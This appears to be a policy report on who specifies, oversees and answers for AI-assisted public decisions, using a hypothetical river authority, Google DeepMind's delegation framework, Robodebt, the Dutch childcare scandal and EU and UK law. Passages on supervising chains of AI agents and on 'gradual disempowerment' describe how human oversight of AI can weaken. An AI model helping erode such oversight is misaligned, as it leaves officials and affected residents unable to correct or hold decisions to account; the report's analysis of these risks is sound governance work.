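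ARIA funded six teams. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on specifications produced through deliberation. The others study AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private data. ARIA's announcement lists the teams' leaders and subjects but no publications, so it provides no evidence about which methods work.

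The projects were due to start in March 2025 and last up to 18 months. ARIA expected some of them to produce decision-making rules that the non-profit machine-learning organisation could adopt. ARIA never chose that organisation, so those rules lost their most obvious user. ARIA also planned to spend another £1 million on studying the social effects of the finished systems, with a call for proposals around late 2026, but its open call is now about cybersecurity.

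Ammann hopes the research will lead to specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard is demanding because it concerns what people would think after learning more, which a survey of their current opinions can't measure.

### Who is at the table?

People with time, money and organisation tend to dominate consultations. The farmers' union can send a representative to every meeting, but tenants in the lowest streets of the town may not have an association. Choosing participants by lot helps if those chosen agree to come, but using AI may make them less likely to agree. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI was involved, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An authority could offer a human facilitator to anyone who wanted one.

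Another response is to ask less of participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save the organisers' time, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A nurse who works nights could be included this way, but she would need a way to check what her representative had agreed to.

Some people affected by a plan have no say in the bargain. If the second plan sends water faster towards a village downstream, and the village has no representative, its losses don't enter Nash's product. With a representative, the village would have a negative gain and could rule the plan out. The authority can find and invite the villagers, but it can't invite unborn people who will live behind the embankment in 2070. It could appoint a trustee to speak for them, or set some limits that no bargain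 may override. Either solution relies on someone's guess about what those people will want. An AI model could guess too, but researchers couldn't yet check its guess the way they checked GPT-4o's predictions about abortion, which they compared with real people's ratings.

### Who frames the question?

Whoever writes the question can influence the answer before anyone deliberates. Someone who asks "How should we compensate farmers for flooding?" has already assumed that the farms will flood. Fish and colleagues mention the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters couldn't choose an intermediate option that might have had more support. Language models can add options that the organisers didn't think of, but this gives some of that influence to whoever instructs the model.

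Under the proportional veto, the choice of candidate statements can determine what a minority is able to block. Suppose farmers are 30% of the participants. If more than 70% of the model's candidate statements would leave the farmland dry, and the farmers prefer all of these to any that would flood it, they can block every statement that would flood it. If nearly all the candidates would flood it in some way, the farmers can block only the worst ones. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the candidates must therefore be broadly acceptable to the voters.

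Konya and colleagues dealt with the problem by having representatives of all sides review and revise the questions before each dialogue. Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on each other's statements alongside the AI's slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements showed that it violated the guarantee. A group the model had overlooked could then prove it by writing the missing statement. Neither safeguard helps people who weren't invited, and the second can't correct a question that excluded a concern.

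### Does acceptance amount to permission?

Tessler and colleagues (2024) suggest that some participants may endorse a group statement because it fairly records the discussion, including what remains in dispute, and not because they agree with all of it. Such an endorsement is a reasonable basis for further talks but a weak one for a specification. A farmer may accept that "some fields will sometimes have to flood" without agreeing that hers may flood three times in ten years.

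Some critics think it is a mistake to treat deliberation as a search for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't want discussion steered towards consensus. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* objects that the Habermas Machine keeps participation private and limits people to producing and rating opinions. Its participants can't question each other, form alliances or challenge the procedure.

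The machine's developers answer part of this question by saying that a group statement may describe several views, and that the machine should be one step in a larger process with carefully chosen participants. But somebody has to run that process, and Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

The river authority could treat the residents' statement as advice and ask for permission separately. Its staff would turn the statement into numerical limits, then show each household how often its own land could flood under them. The board, which has the legal power to decide, would vote on those limits in public and set a date for reviewing them. Some farmers would still object, but they would have seen the limits and would know who voted for them.

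## Who answers for a decision made by many parts?

At 22:10 one November night, an upstream river gauge stops transmitting, and for the next four hours the data feed keeps supplying its last reading. The forecasting model treats that reading as current and predicts a modest inflow. The verifier passes a release schedule based on the forecast, and the duty engineer approves it. By 02:15 the reservoir is almost full, and the river authority has to open the gates suddenly, which floods Mill Street.

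An investigator who compares each part with its specification finds no breach:

| Part | What its specification required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Supply the latest reading received, within two seconds of a request | It supplied the 22:10 reading every time |
| Forecasting model | Predict inflow to within 10% when the readings are current | The reading was old, so the accuracy target didn't apply |
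| Verifier | Pass only schedules that are safe for every inflow in the forecast range | It checked the schedule correctly against a range that was too low |
| Duty engineer | Approve certified schedules unless the display shows a reason to object | She saw a valid certificate, and the display didn't show the reading's age |

The missing requirement is that no forecast may use a reading more than 30 minutes old. It concerns the connection between the feed and the model, but each supplier's contract covered only its own side. If the model's supplier had listed current readings as a formal assumption, a check of the two contracts would have shown that the feed didn't guarantee them. But somebody has to order that check and act on the result.

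Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. The residents of Mill Street can question four parties, and each can truthfully say that its own part worked. The authority could avoid this by making one senior person, such as its director of operations, accountable for the whole arrangement, including the connections between parts. That person would need the power to refuse to run it.

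She would also need a good audit trail, a record that lets outsiders reconstruct the decision. It should show both when the gauge took each reading and when the feed delivered it, because delivery times alone would make the data look current all night. It should also include the version of every program, the inflow range the verifier used and an image of what the engineer saw. This record can show what happened, but it can't establish who was responsible for noticing that the data was old.

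### Google DeepMind's delegation framework

The most detailed recent proposal for assigning such duties is *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind. Under its framework, whoever delegates work must not only divide it up but also settle who has authority over each task, who is responsible for it and how anyone will know that it was done properly. The framework covers delegation from people to AI agents, between agents, and from agents to people.

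It describes tasks by 11 characteristics, including cost, duration and the amount of private information involved. Three matter most for oversight. Verifiability is how cheaply someone can check the result, reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects, and criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Applied to the river authority, they might lead to these arrangements:

| Task | Verifiability | Reversibility | Criticality | Suitable arrangement |
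|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a scheme's costs | High | High | Moderate | An AI agent, with an automatic check |
| Writing to a farmer about a claim | Low | High until the letter goes out | Moderate | An agent drafts the letter and an official sends it |
| Moving the gates in a storm | High for the dam's limits, if the readings are right | Low | High | Permission for this task only, live monitoring and a person who can stop it |
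| Choosing whose land may flood | Low | Low | High | The board decides |

When a result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the framework requires the delegator to keep splitting the task until an available method can check each piece. Tomašev and colleagues call this contract-first decomposition. For example, "Assess the damage at Hill Farm" is too vague to check, but the authority could split it into measuring the flooded area, listing the lost crops, pricing them and applying the compensation rule. A surveyor can check the area, an official can visit the fields, and a program can compare the prices with market data and apply the rule. Whether the farmer should have moved her hay in time is a judgement that further splitting won't make checkable. The framework allows designers to assign such pieces to people.

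Splitting a decision into parts also creates new connections between them. On Mill Street every part would have passed its own check, so the authority also needs to test the whole system, for example with a rehearsal in which engineers freeze a gauge.

### Passing responsibility along a chain

Suppose the authority hires a planning agent, which hires a surveying agent, which hires an image-analysis agent. The image-analysis agent mistakes a car park for a field. Under the framework, the planning agent answers to the authority for the entire job, including its subcontractors' mistakes. It then seeks compensation from the surveying agent, which can seek it from the image-analysis agent.

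The planning agent may not see the image analysis directly, so the surveying agent checks that work, signs a report on it and passes the report up. The planning agent has to judge whether the surveying agent is a competent checker, and an outside body could help by certifying it. Permissions narrow as tasks are passed down, so the image-analysis agent can open only one folder of photographs rather than everything the planning agent can open.

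Long chains can still leave nobody answerable for a decision. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company or insurer must cover any liability it accepts.

Under the framework, agents would deposit a bond before starting work. If the client challenges the result within an agreed period, a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide who gets the money. This suits a translation or code better than a flood wall, whose faults may appear 30 years later. For errors found after the deadline, the framework relies on damage to the agent's reputation, which would do little to help a flooded household if the supplier had closed.

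### How many agents can one person supervise?

Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI agents but give no number, because the answer depends on the task, the agents' reliability and the cost of a mistake. A simple upper limit is

number of agents ≤ time available ÷ (requests per agent × time per request)

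If the duty engineer has 420 minutes in a shift, each agent sends her five requests, and a proper review takes six minutes, she can supervise at most 14 agents. In a storm each agent might send 20 requests, which cuts the limit to three. An authority that sets the number of agents based on quiet days will overload her in a storm, when her judgement matters most. The formula also leaves out fatigue and the time it takes to switch between cases.

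Tomašev and colleagues want the system to let routine work through and to require a written justification or manual step when a case is uncertain or unusual. Too many interruptions would cause alarm fatigue, and people would start approving by habit. On Mill Street, this design would have helped only if the system had detected that the reading was out of date.

The paper proposes this framework but reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces errors or makes it easier to find who is responsible. Some ingredients exist, including digital signatures, restricted permissions and standard protocols for communication between agents, but the researchers find gaps in those protocols. Google's A2A, which lets agents find each other and exchange tasks, accepts a task marked as complete without further verification. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and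 data, has no mechanism for liability. The researchers sketch extra fields that could fill some of these gaps.

They also expect thorough checking to cost more and take longer, which could make safety a luxury. They therefore propose guaranteeing every user a minimum level of reliability. For a public body, that would mean checking a tenant's claim as carefully as a landowner's.

### Why responsibility may stay in one organisation

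Cheap agents make it easier to buy each part of a process from a different company. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that this won't necessarily divide responsibility among those companies. They distinguish the place where users start and direct the work from the place where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and defends it later. An AI agent can move the work to an outside company while the duty to defend the result stays where it was.

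Their theory depends on verification cost, which is the cost of establishing that a result is correct and defensible, and on whether a contract, a professional rule or insurance can transfer responsibility to someone else. They expect organisations to buy a capability as a separate component when checking is cheap and responsibility can be transferred. Otherwise, they expect one organisation to keep control of the evidence, review and signature. A job that includes both kinds of work would be split. For example, the river authority could buy software that reads dates from claim forms but decide the claims itself.

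This would hold even if every program had a neat interface. A supplier might agree to pay for a faulty forecast, but the residents would still expect the authority to explain why their street flooded. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to advise business owners on local rules. The chatbot used models bought from outside companies but gave advice in the city's name, and it wrongly told business owners that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.

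Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move from its official systems into informal instructions to AI agents. For example, an engineer at the authority might have told an agent to "use the last reading if a gauge is slow". That instruction would be a safety policy with no owner, version history or test. The authority would eventually have to find every such instruction and reconcile it with its official rules.

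The paper develops seven propositions and illustrates them with cases from law, auditing and medicine, but doesn't test them. It also predicts that the boundary will move, since better verification tools or trusted certification could let more work leave the organisation, and a serious failure could bring it back. The theory explains why organisations might keep responsibility inside, but a single organisation can still fail to exercise it, as happened in Australia.

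### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used tax records to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave annual totals. If a recipient didn't supply better evidence, the scheme could divide the annual total evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June. She earned A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income, and she receives a demand for money she doesn't owe.

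The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on this averaging. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

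A verifier that compared the software with its specification would not have stopped the scheme, because the software averaged incomes as instructed. Opaque technology wasn't the cause, since people had written the rules in code. A program that checked each decision against the statute might have exposed the missing step between annual and fortnightly income, but officials already knew of the legal problem. An analysis by BTW Media, drawing on the Royal Commission's report, describes advice during the scheme's development that the law would have to change first. The government went ahead without changing it.

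Many people concluded from the Robodebt affair that the remedy was a human checkpoint. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Yet the scheme began with a more manual stage in 2015, when, as BTW Media points out, staff could also use averaged income if better evidence was missing. A checkpoint would have helped if staff had been required to obtain payslips before claiming a debt, but staff who only checked that the calculation followed the rule would have approved the debt.

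Better records might have exposed the problem sooner. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of six people. One had intentionally misled officials of another department while a 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, and in 2017 the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Direct access to the original legal advice and decision records would have made both deceptions harder. An agency's own log offers less protection if the agency chooses which parts outsiders see.

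Some people challenged their debts and won. Challenges were difficult from the start because the letters didn't explain the basis of the debts, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but didn't end the use of averaging for everyone else.

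This is a failure of contestability, the ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, published business rules, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and that they stop collecting disputed debts unless the law expressly allowed them to continue.

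A river authority could go further and automatically suspend a compensation rule when, for example, three appeals succeed on the same legal ground. This would sometimes suspend a sound rule, so an independent lawyer should be able to reinstate it quickly and publish the reasons.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government later recognised many more. The demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros because officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who received €10,000 for childcare and couldn't prove she had paid her own €500 share might have to return all €10,000.

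The tax administration also used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax administration still held dual-nationality records for about 1.4 million people, although it should have deleted them years earlier. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

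A separate fairness check could have caught the use of nationality before the model was used, if the checkers could see its inputs. That would have reduced discrimination in choosing whom to investigate. But parents investigated for other reasons would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule, which came from how officials and judges read the law.

The scheme already had human reviewers, but they received a suspicion without the evidence behind it. Courts could also review decisions, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned the following month.

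Warnings had come earlier from people with relevant knowledge. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose benefits the administration had stopped, and one of the administration's own lawyers advised it to compensate parents. This lawyer would have learned little from more detailed logs, but they could have helped the parents, some of whom later received their files with large parts blacked out.

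Australian tribunals often ruled for claimants, but their rulings did not change the scheme. In the Netherlands, judges ruled against claimants for years. An automatic suspension after successful appeals might have worked in Australia, but it would have had no effect in the Netherlands before 2019. Someone outside the normal Dutch appeal route would have needed the power to suspend collection because of the harm it was causing.

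### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires the systems to log events automatically.

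These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including public benefits and safety components in water supply. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 would require a display that lets the duty engineer recognise a problem, so hiding the age of the reading would be hard to defend. But it doesn't require anyone to prove that overseers catch mistakes at an acceptable rate, and earlier experiments give good reason to doubt that they do. The Act will also entitle people to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but it exempts critical infrastructure. A farmer refused a public benefit could therefore be entitled to an explanation, while the residents of Mill Street would not be.

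Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a contract or consent allows automation, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

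Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German agency calculated credit scores and banks decided on the loans. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final decision to someone else. If officials at the river authority almost always followed an AI model's recommendation to refuse a claim, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision.

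The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case of February 2025 concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the system had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

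How well an organisation can meet this duty depends on its technology. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish between hand-written rules, models whose logic experts can inspect, opaque models whose logic they can't, general-purpose models, and agents. An authority can quote a hand-written rule exactly. It may have only an approximate explanation for an opaque model, and a general-purpose model's own account of its reasons may be wrong.

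Article 22 protects people when their personal data are used to make a decision about them, so it wouldn't cover a gate movement that floods a whole street. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version, so organisations there may automate a wider range of significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Britain has no general law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps. They include the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, and inadequate liability and redress. The AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary cooperation, but it isn't a regulator, and nothing guarantees action when its assessment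 differs from a company's.

The committee suggests combining several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights with remedies. Its report isn't law. The report also focuses on developers of advanced models, so even if its proposals were fully adopted, they might not settle who answers for an outdated gauge reading in a system that a public body assembled itself.

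### Will officials become scapegoats?

The duty engineer couldn't have known that the reading was old, but she could easily be blamed because her name is on the schedule that flooded Mill Street. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of agents merely to absorb liability. Rystrøm and colleagues see the same danger when responsibility is spread among a model, its data, its designers and its users.

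One answer is to hold people responsible in proportion to the control they had. Before blaming the engineer, investigators would ask whether she had the information, time and authority to reject the schedule, and whether she had a safe alternative. She had no sign that the reading was old, so responsibility moves to whoever approved the display and to the director who accepted the system as a whole. If the display had shown "reading 4 hours old" in red, she would bear more responsibility for approving the schedule.

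If this rule is too generous, everyone could blame the system, so the director's responsibility has to cover faults that no single part reveals. The authority could also compensate residents before establishing who was at fault, then recover the money from any supplier responsible. Residents would get help sooner, and investigators would have less reason to blame whoever is most convenient.

Robodebt suggests that blame doesn't always fall on the most junior people. An official taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, a former department head, accounted for 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that staff sought legal advice.

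Many victims had the opposite complaint, that too little happened to those in charge. The anti-corruption commission ruled out referring the two officials for criminal charges, as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who had initiated the scheme, and said he failed to realise that advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. A minister who relies on a misleading summary resembles the engineer who relies on a misleading display, except that the minister can demand the original legal advice. The Royal Commission recommended attaching such advice to new policy proposals, which would make it harder for ministers to claim they didn't know about it.

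### What institutions lose when people leave

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Nora Ammann, argues more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, workers and officials, and each group can refuse to cooperate. If AI does more of the work, leaders have less reason to maintain that cooperation, and institutions may come to serve human interests less well even if no AI system seizes power.

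At the river authority, a director who wanted to ignore farmers' complaints would today have to persuade 20 clerks to stop answering them. Some would object, and one might call a newspaper. If AI agents answered the complaints instead, the director would have the same legal powers but could stop the replies by editing one instruction, with no clerks to resist.

But in both scandals, thousands of officials sent letters, collected debts and defended decisions in court, so a large staff doesn't guarantee a humane institution. AI could also help people who now give up. An agent that finds the right form, gathers old payslips and drafts an appeal would have been valuable to Robodebt's victims. Rystrøm and colleagues cite work suggesting that such agents could make services easier to use, but could also send agencies more requests than they can handle.

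People outside the agencies nevertheless did much to end the schemes. Legal aid lawyers brought the Australian test case that led the government to abandon averaging as the sole basis for debts in 2019, and journalists and members of parliament kept attention on the Dutch parents' cases. An authority that automated its appeals as well as its decisions would remove some of the people most likely to notice a bad rule. The argument about gradual loss of influence is still mostly theoretical, and neither scandal tests it, because both happened in institutions with many human staff.

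Legal reform may also miss part of the problem. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. For the river authority, one such cause might be a savings target that rewards managers for refusing claims, and an AI model given the same target would pursue it without objecting.

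The Royal Commission wanted agencies to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes, and senior officials to spend time in frontline jobs. The authority could apply this to its AI systems by keeping people on its complaint line and giving them the right to request that a system be halted. Managers would have to answer each request in writing, and staff could take an unanswered one to an outside auditor without risking their jobs.
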